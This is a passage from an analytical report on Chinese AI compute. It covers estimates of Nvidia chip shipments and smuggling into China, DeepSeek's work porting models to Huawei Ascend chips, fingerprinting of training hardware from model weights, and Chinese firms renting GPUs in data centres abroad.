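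The known estimates of smuggling are also much lower than IDC's figure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. IDC's 678,000 in six months would be almost ten times the median rate. If all of them had been B200s at $30,000 to $40,000 each, they would have cost $20 billion to $27 billion, or 11% to 15% of Nvidia's worldwide sales in the two quarters to July 2026.

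**Resale** covers chips that someone bought legally and sold on, including used ones. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. They gave no number, but small quantities would hardly amount to a third of the market. Reselling a chip inside China does not add to the number of accelerators there, so IDC should count it once at most.

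**Workstation and other less powerful cards** fit the numbers better. Nvidia can sell some products to China without a licence because they are below the American thresholds, and Chinese companies put many such cards into servers. Kress told investors in August 2025 that China still provided a low single-digit percentage of data-centre revenue, in a quarter with no H20 sales there. At 2%, that would be about $800 million, enough for 200,000 cards at $4,000 each. Two such quarters would account for more than half of IDC's 678,000.

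Nvidia also reports some of these cards outside its data-centre business. Its Edge Computing division, which includes PCs, workstations, robots and cars, had revenue of $7.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026. A workstation card sold to Alibaba could be counted there, so Nvidia could correctly report no data-centre compute revenue from the sale even if Alibaba used the card to run Qwen.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The list price is about $11,400. 杨 (2026) reports in *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元* ("ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly order over 3 million Nvidia GPUs worth more than $35 billion") that all Chinese orders exceed 6 million, but that Nvidia expects to make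 at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027.

Nvidia has told partners that it may fill only 5% to 10% of these orders, a warning also reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). That would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards, worth $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion. Customers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have a reason to order too much, so the orders overstate demand. Still, Alibaba is trying to buy at least 100,000 Nvidia cards even though it makes the most popular open-weight models and has its own chip unit, so it clearly still relies on American hardware.

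The RTX PRO 5500 is too new to be in IDC's count. Earlier cards at a similar price could not account for all 678,000 cards either, because that many at $11,400 each would cost $7.7 billion, more than half of the Edge Computing division's worldwide revenue in the two quarters to July 2026. For IDC's count to be consistent with that revenue, the cards would have to be cheaper or spread between the two divisions.

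IDC's method determines how many of these products the total includes. IDC may also count chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad, which would add advanced chips that never entered China. Outsiders cannot check this without IDC's underlying data.

The most likely explanation is that cheaper, legal cards make up most of the 678,000, with some H20s from older stock and a smaller number of diverted chips. This would also bring IDC's estimate closer to Bernstein's. If Nvidia's cards averaged half the computing power of an H20, its 34% of units would be only 11% of the computing power, not far from the 8% that Bernstein forecast for the year. A few tens of thousands of smuggled B200s would raise the 11% considerably, and those chips are the hardest to count.

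## Engineering tests: Chinese models on Chinese chips

DeepSeek answers some of its users' requests on Huawei's Ascend chips. By its own measurements, each Ascend chip does about a third of the work of a competing chip that is probably Nvidia's B200. Chinese laboratories have done much less of their training on Ascend, and the published weights of several leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, contain traces of Nvidia's newest hardware. The claim that Chinese companies tune their models for Chinese chips is therefore much better supported for inference than for training.

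### What moving a model to Ascend involves

A PyTorch program written for Nvidia's chips calls CUDA in many places, so an engineer who moves it to Ascend first has to redirect those calls. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model that interprets and generates images. Its developers loaded a Huawei add-on before any of the model's own code. The add-on sends every CUDA call to Ascend's software, so nobody had to edit those calls in the model's files. The developers trained the model entirely on Ascend chips and also serve it on them.

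Redirecting a call only works if Ascend has an equivalent routine. Routines that run on the chip are called kernels, and each carries out one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. An Ascend chip divides the work between Cube cores, which multiply grids, and Vector cores, which handle the smaller steps in between, such as rescaling results. Engineers adapting an Nvidia kernel have to decide which cores will do each step, and often end up writing a new kernel. In Intern Lumina U2, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The fast Nvidia routine for running all the experts together is written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs, so the team rebuilt it with a Huawei routine that multiplies grids in groups.

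Kernels can also fail without crashing. Nvidia's own inference software, TensorRT-LLM, had a kernel that assumed DeepSeek's models represent each token with 4,096 numbers, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. The software stopped with an error until Nvidia's engineers removed the check that produced it, after which it generated invalid text. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that more than a week passed before their team supplied a repair. Nvidia made this mistake on its own chips, so engineers working with Ascend can expect plenty of similar ones.

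A compiler automates some of the work. The engineer describes an operation in a higher-level language, and the compiler cuts the grids into tiles that fit in the chip's fastest memory and orders the steps so the cores are rarely idle. If both makes of chip have compilers, engineers can start from the same description on each, although they still adjust the result by hand for speed.

Software cannot raise a chip's memory bandwidth, so developers try to reduce how much the chip has to read. While a model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the KV cache, which stores results for all the earlier tokens. DeepSeek V4 compresses this cache about 50-fold for a text of a million tokens. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend inference in mind.

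Users can also store the weights with fewer bits. vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes a version for Ascend that needs two servers, each with eight 128-gigabyte units. At four bits each, V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, about 40% of the two servers' memory. The KV cache and working data use the rest.

Large mixture-of-experts models also need fast links between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and every token has to travel to its experts and back. In the test machines used in *MixServe* (2026), a paper on serving software, Nvidia's H20s could exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second within a server, and Huawei's older Ascend 910Bs up to 60. The Ascend figure is probably for one connection between two chips, whereas Nvidia's is the total for a chip. With seven such connections in an eight-chip server, a 910B would reach 420 gigabytes a second, a little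 under half the H20's speed.

Good kernels offset some of this delay by computing while data is in transit. DeepSeek's MegaMoE kernel splits the experts' work into waves and computes one wave while the next is in transit. In theory this makes the mixture-of-experts step of the smaller V4 Flash model up to 1.92 times as fast, which implies that a simple kernel spends almost half of that step on communication.

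### DeepSeek's Ascend libraries

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, only Nvidia's software could run them from the first day. Huawei's management decided on January 28, 2025 to support the models quickly on its cloud, according to a book cited in 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) ("Chinese chips to train Chinese models: DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Ascend"). By September 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp could run on Huawei's Ascend chips at launch, as Tom's Hardware reported, and the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon had prepared for it too. V4 also ran on Ascend from its first day in April 2026, and DeepSeek served part of its paid interface on Huawei's chips.

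Until then, much of the public Ascend software for DeepSeek's models had come from Huawei. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend support for six of the libraries it uses on Nvidia's chips, according to Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. Four of them cover the main steps of moving a model:

| Library | What it does |
|---|---|
| TileLang | Provides a language and compiler for writing kernels |
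| DeepGEMM | Multiplies grids of numbers |
| FlashMLA | Runs attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones |
| DeepEP | Moves tokens between chips that hold different experts |

The other two are TileKernels and DeepSelect. TileLang comes from a separate open-source project, and in 2025 DeepSeek was already recommending it to researchers for trying out new kernels.

The notes that accompany FlashMLA allow a direct comparison. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* ("DeepSeek reveals: each Ascend card earns 118 yuan an hour") gives its speeds in trillions of operations a second:

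| Stage | Ascend 950 | Nvidia B200 | Ascend's speed relative to the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 425 | 1,350 | 31% |
| Decode | 372 | 1,024 | 36% |

The Ascend 950's total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000, or 22% of the B200's roughly 36,000, so the Ascend chip does better in this routine than its TPP would suggest. After an update in late November, DeepSeek's FlashMLA reached 98.5% of the Ascend chip's available computing power in prefill and 86.1% in decode. Both percentages match the speeds in the table if the ceiling is about 432 trillion operations a second. Better software could then add less than 2% in prefill and at most 16% in decode, so nearly all of the remaining gap in this routine comes from the hardware.

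Shan and Patel describe the relationship between Huawei and DeepSeek as an exchange. Huawei has no leading AI laboratory of its own to show what its chips can do, and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027, and consider Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed".

Epoch AI, by contrast, judges CANN to be years behind CUDA. The disagreement probably arises largely because each has different users in mind. DeepSeek can assign its own engineers to a problem, but most companies depend on public software. On Ascend that usually means a vLLM plug-in that replaces large parts of vLLM itself. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving models on Ascend, the plug-in has only some of the Nvidia version's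 features, and the set changes from release to release. A bank that runs DeepSeek's models on Ascend benefits from DeepSeek's work, but it may have to solve the problems itself if it runs a less popular model.

### Inference: what SemiAnalysis and DeepSeek measured

SemiAnalysis tested an Ascend 950PR, the prefill version of the chip, with 28 Cube cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. It timed how long the cores waited for data as more tasks were started at once. The delay was about 134 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) with up to 18 tasks, 182 with 56, and 391 with 64. The chip has 56 Vector cores, so tasks beyond 56 seem to wait for a second round.

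Engineers need such measurements to write fast kernels, but these don't show how fast a complete model runs. In June, SemiAnalysis had also studied a Huawei-supplied recording of a DeepSeek V4 model running on 16 processors of the decode version, the 950DT. Shan and colleagues saw that the chips did much of their communication while computing. They left a like-for-like comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 for a later article.

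DeepSeek published the most complete figures. On December 1, 2026, it released the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its models, with a record of live traffic from 16:00 to 18:00 that day. The model, V4.1 Flash, ran on a Huawei system that connects 128 Ascend 950DT cards. The median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and 90% waited no more than 459 milliseconds. Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second, much faster than people read.

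DeepSeek set these results beside those of a competing system it did not name:

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Tokens processed per card, per second | About 26,000 | About 78,000 |
| Revenue per card, per hour | 117.9 yuan (about $17) | 318.1 yuan (about $45) |

赵 suspects that the competitor is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code supports that generation of chips and the gap is about the same as in FlashMLA. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports the wait. The commentary *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* ("DeepSeek opens its Huawei Ascend inference code: 118 yuan an hour per card"; 大G看科技, 2026) gives the processing speeds.

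Caching explains much of the speed. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, but the system could reuse stored results for 97.2% of those tokens, usually because a user sends the whole conversation again with each new message. The cards had to process only about 2,700 new tokens per request on average before answering, so the 277 milliseconds do not show how quickly Ascend cards would process a new 98,000-token document.

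DeepSeek charges 1 yuan for a million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan for a million cached ones. 大G看科技 calculates that a card could process 94 million tokens an hour if all were new, and about 3.35 billion if the share of cached tokens matched DeepSeek's. Token counts such as OpenRouter's can therefore greatly overstate the demand for chips when users run long conversations or automated agents.

The same commentary attributes 59% of the card's revenue to new tokens and 41% to cached ones. This split is only a rough guide, because the calculation behind it gives 127 yuan an hour at 80% load, 8% more than DeepSeek reported, even though it leaves out what customers pay for output.

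In calculating the revenue figure, DeepSeek also assumed that the cards were 80% busy and applied off-peak prices, although the two hours fell in its peak period. At peak prices the figure would be 235.8 yuan. Revenue would be lower over a full day if the cards were less busy at night.

DeepSeek did not disclose what the Ascend cards cost to buy and run. Since an Ascend card earns 37% as much revenue as the competitor, it is the better investment if its total cost is less than 37% as high. If a B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000, an Ascend card would have to cost less than about $11,000 to $15,000, counting the purchase price alone. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, divided by Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips, gives an average of $8,000 per chip. The 950DT probably costs more than that, and a data centre needs three times as many Ascend cards, plus the space and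 power for them. Even so, Ascend may well be competitive on cost. Its advantage is larger inside China, where sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for a Blackwell server in October.

The release will help other companies, but it is not enough for them to reproduce DeepSeek's results. 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) ("DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei's Ascend platform") reports that Chinese companies can use the code to run DeepSeek's models equally well on their own Ascend cards. But Faisal notes that the release leaves out the systems for storing the KV cache, running prefill and decode on different cards, and balancing requests among copies of the model. With 97.2% of input coming from the cache, a company without an equally good caching system would earn much less per card.

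### Training: harder work and fewer results

Training starts with pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns from text, and ends with post-training, a shorter stage in which developers teach it to follow instructions and perform particular tasks. If one of the thousands of chips used in pre-training fails, the whole group usually stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model, whereas a chip that fails during inference interrupts only the requests it was handling.

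In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips but had no successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. In June 2026 Shen wrote that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

That same month, a team from Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen, one of them a branch of Harbin Institute of Technology, completed post-training of DeepSeek V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Feng (2026) reported this in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, based on a social media post by the Shenzhen government. The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters, while cheaper methods change only a small part of a model.

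DeepSeek did not participate. The team could do this work because DeepSeek had published the model's weights, and the work gave Huawei a demanding test of its hardware.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training V4 models on Ascend, appears to describe the same project. It lists three difficulties: storing the parameters and the records needed to update them, moving tokens among experts, and writing special kernels for V4's attention. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 3.2 terabytes, the memory of 25 Ascend 910C chips. The usual training method also keeps two running averages for every parameter, and at four bytes each these take another 12.8 terabytes, or 100 chips. The intermediate results of each step take up additional memory.

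Nvidia users face the same problem, but they have a well-developed public toolkit for it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, reports cutting the memory needed to train DeepSeek V3 from 199.5 gigabytes per chip to under 80. The software sustained 368 trillion operations a second per chip on 1,024 H100s and 1,048 trillion on 256 GB200s. The Ascend project has no equally simple speed figure, so its success is little help in estimating the time or cost of pre-training on Huawei's chips.

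A few Chinese models have gone further, including Intern Lumina U2, although its makers write that memory per chip was the tightest limit on training. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 language model entirely on specialised AI chips. These models show that training on Chinese hardware is possible, but they do not lead in downloads or test scores.

### Traces of Nvidia chips in Chinese weights

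The best evidence about the leading models comes from their weights. Developers begin training by filling a model with random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. On Nvidia's chips, the pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers, but faint traces of the original pattern remain. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on November 12, 2026, Will DePue used these traces to identify the chips. He searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for matches with the published weights.

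Six recent models match Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which needs an American licence for export to China. The chip numbers below are estimates of what each training run would have needed:

| Model | Developer | Released | Matching chips | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
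| M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Not estimated |

With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above normal variation, but the best match for each of the six models is between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. DePue confirmed the results for V4 Flash and Kimi K3 on actual Blackwell chips.

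The estimates are much less certain. The full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips, because the calculation relies on assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran and how long training lasted.

The matches show which chips developers used to create the starting values. A laboratory could create them on a few Blackwell chips and then train on Ascend, but it would have little reason to. Developers normally create the starting values on the machines they are about to train on, and a Chinese laboratory that had trained a leading model on Huawei's chips would probably have announced it.

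American officials have reached the same conclusion about Moonshot by other means. They say the company bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). The weights cannot show where the chips were or how the companies got access to them, and renting Blackwell chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026.

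The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, which includes the H800, H100 and H200. He found no trace of Nvidia in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which is consistent with the company's account. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the companies that contribute most to the download counts, both appear to have trained their recent models on American chips.

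### The plan for DeepSeek V5

DeepSeek may soon try Huawei's chips again. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on November 3, 2026 that the company plans to train its next-generation model, V5, on Ascend. 东方财富网 specifies that this includes pre-training. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 as the core training hardware.

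These accounts rely on unnamed industry sources and may all come from the same ones. In September, by contrast, Bloomberg's sources said that DeepSeek had no plans to train on the Ascend chips it was ordering for a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

The number of chips needed is unlikely to stop DeepSeek from training V5 on Ascends. A Blackwell B200 has about 4.5 times the TPP of an Ascend 950, so a training run that takes 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips would take roughly 9,000 to 11,000 Ascends if they worked as efficiently. V5 will probably be larger than V4 Pro, but even 50,000 chips would be a small part of Huawei's output. It is harder to keep that many chips working together. The Shenzhen team's announcement mentions only about 1,000, and those were used for the easier stage of training.

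### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips in 2026 is probably near the upper end of the plausible range. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei shipments in China in the first half of the year, so Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million, unless it is exporting many chips or adding to its stocks. If shipments stayed level, the total would be about 1.1 million.

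DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is about 11% of Epoch AI's estimate of supply for the whole year, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips. At the three-to-one ratio in DeepSeek's own record, the cluster would do the work of about 53,000 of the competing cards.

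Only some of Huawei's processors and memory stacks reach their target speed, according to Shan and Patel, so the company sells several versions and pairs weaker processors with weaker memory. Nvidia sorts only its processors by speed. Two Ascend 950s can therefore differ in both computing power and memory bandwidth, and a count of chips tends to overstate what buyers can do with them.

Memory may be as much of a constraint as processors. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and in September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 would use the company's own memory design. DeepSeek has ordered the decode version, which needs the fastest of this memory.

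Demand for Chinese chips is rising. Faisal mentions reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 Nvidia budgets towards them because of the American restrictions. If Huawei cannot fill its largest domestic customers' orders, it will have few chips left to sell abroad, however well Chinese models run on them.

### Whose chips Chinese developers tune for

DeepSeek's V4 ran on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips on the day it came out, though Jensen Huang had feared that a DeepSeek model would appear first on Huawei's. The DeepInfer program also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek is giving Ascend the attention that Nvidia's chips already had, while still supporting Nvidia. Nvidia reports that V4 Pro reaches more than 150 tokens a second per user on a GB200 system. The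 model that reaches 138 on Ascend is much smaller.

A chipmaker that starts behind can catch up quickly when a model's weights are public. On AMD's MI355X, V4 Pro at first produced one or two tokens a second per user, too slow to be useful. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised its throughput more than a hundredfold. Better software also increased the B200's output from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt over about six weeks. An advantage that a laboratory gives one make of chip at launch may therefore last only weeks, if the rival chipmaker considers the model important enough to work on.

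DeepSeek's support matters more for Huawei because Ascend started from a much weaker position. A Chinese buyer who cannot get Blackwell chips can now run one of the best open models on Ascend at reasonable speed and cost, which was not possible in early 2025. A buyer with a free choice would still get about three times as much work from each Nvidia card. The evidence for other Chinese laboratories is thinner than for DeepSeek, and Huawei does much of the tuning of their models for Ascend. Shan and colleagues describe Huawei's strategy as having kernels and instructions ready whenever a Chinese laboratory releases a new design.

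DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to have moved to newer Nvidia chips for pre-training in 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. DeepSeek's V5 could change that. If DeepSeek publishes the weights, outsiders can use DePue's method to check them for traces of Nvidia's chips, as was done with LongCat-2.0, instead of relying on unnamed sources.

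## Contracts and market surveys: American cloud companies and Chinese customers

The Chinese internet group Tencent agreed in 2026 to rent more than 100,000 advanced AI chips from the American cloud company Oracle for five years. The chips are in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, and the deal is Tencent's largest outside China, according to ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026) ("Tencent rents 100,000 chips from Oracle to speed up its AI systems"), a Russian account of a Financial Times report. No American cloud company has announced an AI contract of that size inside China.

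American cloud companies can earn money from Chinese AI by selling computing in mainland China, renting chips abroad to Chinese companies, or running Chinese open-weight models for customers elsewhere. Open weights affect each business differently. They did little damage to American cloud sales in mainland China, because licensing, data law and state procurement had already confined Amazon and Microsoft to a small share of the market.

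### Amazon, Microsoft and Google in mainland China

China regulates cloud computing as a telecommunications service and requires sellers to hold a data-centre licence, which foreign-owned companies have generally been unable to get. Amazon and Microsoft therefore license their technology to Chinese companies, which run the services and sign the contracts with customers. Sinnet operates the Beijing region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and NWCD operates the Ningxia region. 21Vianet operates Microsoft's Azure. In 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy the Beijing region's equipment for up to 2 billion yuan, because Chinese law did not allow Amazon to own it.

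A multinational company loses much of the benefit of an American cloud under this arrangement. Its AWS account in Beijing is separate from its account in the rest of the world, so its engineers have to maintain two systems. New AWS services also often reach the Chinese regions late or not at all.

Google has no cloud region in mainland China, and its nearest are in Hong Kong and Taiwan. It moved its Chinese search engine to Hong Kong in 2010 after it stopped censoring results. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that Google had dropped a project, Isolated Region, that would have let it sell cloud services in countries with strict data rules, including China.

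Data laws gave Chinese companies another reason to choose a local cloud. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal and other important data in China, and two laws passed in 2021 tightened the rules on sending data abroad. AWS and Azure can store data in China too, but the American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that American companies control, even if it is stored abroad.

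Government bodies and state-owned companies, which are among the largest buyers, have been moving away from foreign technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a 2022 directive, Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. Many of these buyers prefer private or hybrid clouds, which run at least partly on machines reserved for one customer. IDC valued that market at 145 billion yuan in 2025, and Huawei had the largest share in the second half of the year, according to Sina's *中国混合云市场首破千亿！华为拿下最大份额* (2026) ("China's hybrid cloud market passes 100 billion yuan for the first time; Huawei takes the largest share").

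In 2024 China began to lift the limits on foreign ownership of data-centre services in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. By then Chinese cloud companies had most of the customers.

#### How small the American share is

Amazon does not disclose its cloud revenue in China. Sinnet publishes accounts, but its cloud revenue includes businesses other than AWS. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that China provided about 1.5% of the company's revenue. That was roughly $3.7 billion a year, and it included Windows and Office as well as Azure.

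The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, put the Chinese cloud market at 1,069 billion yuan in 2025, up 29% from 2024, according to 桐欣 (2026), *中国云计算市场规模3年后或突破2.5万亿，结构持续优化* ("China's cloud market could pass 2.5 trillion yuan in three years"). The 2024 market was therefore about 829 billion yuan, or $115 billion. Even if all of Microsoft's Chinese revenue that year had come from Azure, its share of the market would have been about 3%. By the institute's figures, Microsoft had about 15% of the worldwide market in 2025 and AWS about 16%.

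AWS has done better than Azure in China. IDC ranked AWS fifth in public-cloud infrastructure in 2021, with a single-digit share, behind Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and China Telecom. Alibaba did not release its first open Qwen model until August 2023.

The newest surveys cover only AI cloud services, meaning rented AI chips, tools for building models, and models that customers pay for by use. They disagree on the size of the market:

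| Research firm | China's AI cloud market, 2025 | Alibaba's share |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 56.7 billion yuan | 38.1% |
| Frost & Sullivan | 59.6 billion yuan | 40.1% |
| IDC | 68.4 billion yuan | Not available |

Omdia's figures come from an Alibaba Cloud announcement in Sina's *中国AI云市场阿里云占比38.1%稳居第一！* (2026, "Alibaba Cloud holds first place in China's AI cloud market with 38.1%"). IDC's total comes from Securities Times' *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* ("IDC: China's AI cloud market reached 68.4 billion yuan in 2025"). Frost & Sullivan placed Baidu second with 16.6%, ByteDance's Volcano Engine third with 13.4% and the AI company SenseTime fourth with 7.1%, according to IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告* (2026, "Frost & Sullivan's full-stack AI cloud report").

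If Frost & Sullivan counted foreign companies, none of them can have had a larger share than SenseTime's 7.1%, or 4.2 billion yuan (about $600 million). The same limit would apply to Huawei and Tencent. That limit seems low for Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, so the survey's definition of the market may exclude much of what Huawei sells.

### Chinese tenants of data centres abroad

Five rental deals are public in enough detail to compare. One is the Oracle lease, and two involve Nscale, a British cloud company. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The rented chips, 2,304 Nvidia B200s, are in Norway, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*. Nscale did not name ByteDance in its filing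 to sell shares in the United States, and a supporting document identified Spring only as a significant customer.

Nscale has reached agreements worth about $3 billion with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Under one agreement, Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia (EconoTimes, *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements*, 2026).

*Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, describes the other two deals. Tencent obtained 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company, in contracts worth $1.2 billion, and the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rented 2,300 in Indonesia.

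The last column of the table compares each deal with the November rule's limit of 12,000,000 TPP. It uses the B200's TPP of 36,000 for every chip, although the GB300 is faster and Oracle's chips may be a different type.

| Tenant | Landlord | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Oracle (American), Southeast Asia | More than 100,000 | 300 |
| Tencent | Datasection (Japanese) | 15,000 | 45 |
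| Tencent | Nscale (British), Indonesia | About 6,000 | 18 |
| ByteDance | Nscale (British), Norway | 2,304 | 7 |
| INF Tech | A data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 | 7 |

Together these deals cover about 126,000 chips, four-fifths of them in Oracle's lease. If they all run at the speed of a B200, they equal about 286,000 H100s. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Known contracts account for less than a third of the central estimate, so either most rentals are private or the estimate is too high.

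If the estimate is about right, Chinese companies can use more computing power abroad than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Market surveys of China don't count that computing power. Chinese companies use some of it to train open-weight models. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to 황 (2026), *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* ("US government moves to block Chinese companies' use of AI chips abroad").

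#### Who earns the money

The Datasection contracts work out to $80,000 a chip. If they run for three years, Tencent pays about $3 an hour for each chip. At that price, Oracle's 100,000 chips would bring in about $2.6 billion a year, or $13 billion over five years. Oracle has to buy the chips before renting them out, which would bring Nvidia $3 billion to $4 billion at $30,000 to $40,000 a chip. That is more than the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the autumn quarter of 2026.

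The nationality of the cloud provider matters to American cloud companies but hardly to Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips whether Tencent rents them from Oracle, Britain's Nscale or Japan's Datasection, but an American company collects the rent only when the provider is Oracle.

#### Chips that do not stay with the landlord

Some chips sold to data centres in Southeast Asia have gone on to China, which is diversion rather than offshore compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, find signs of this in trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. Taiwan records the first country a server is sent to, while China records the country where it was made, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's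 data and as an import from Taiwan in China's.

The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues, who also draw on private sources, count at least $11 billion of these servers in 2026. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security's middle estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips.

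SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.3 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is 750,000 to 1.15 million chips, which presumably arrived over several years. Diversion on this scale would explain more of the Nvidia shipments in IDC's count than one would expect from the high prices in mainland China.

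On November 24 the US government put Megaspeed, the Singapore company under criminal investigation, and six related companies on the Entity List. Malaysia then told its data centres not to serve them, according to Mustaffa (2026), *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Megaspeed was probably not the only channel. In an interview in Leong (2026), *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, Jing Yang of The Information describes a $7.5 billion gap in the accounting for chips that points to other intermediaries.

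### The November rule applied to one contract

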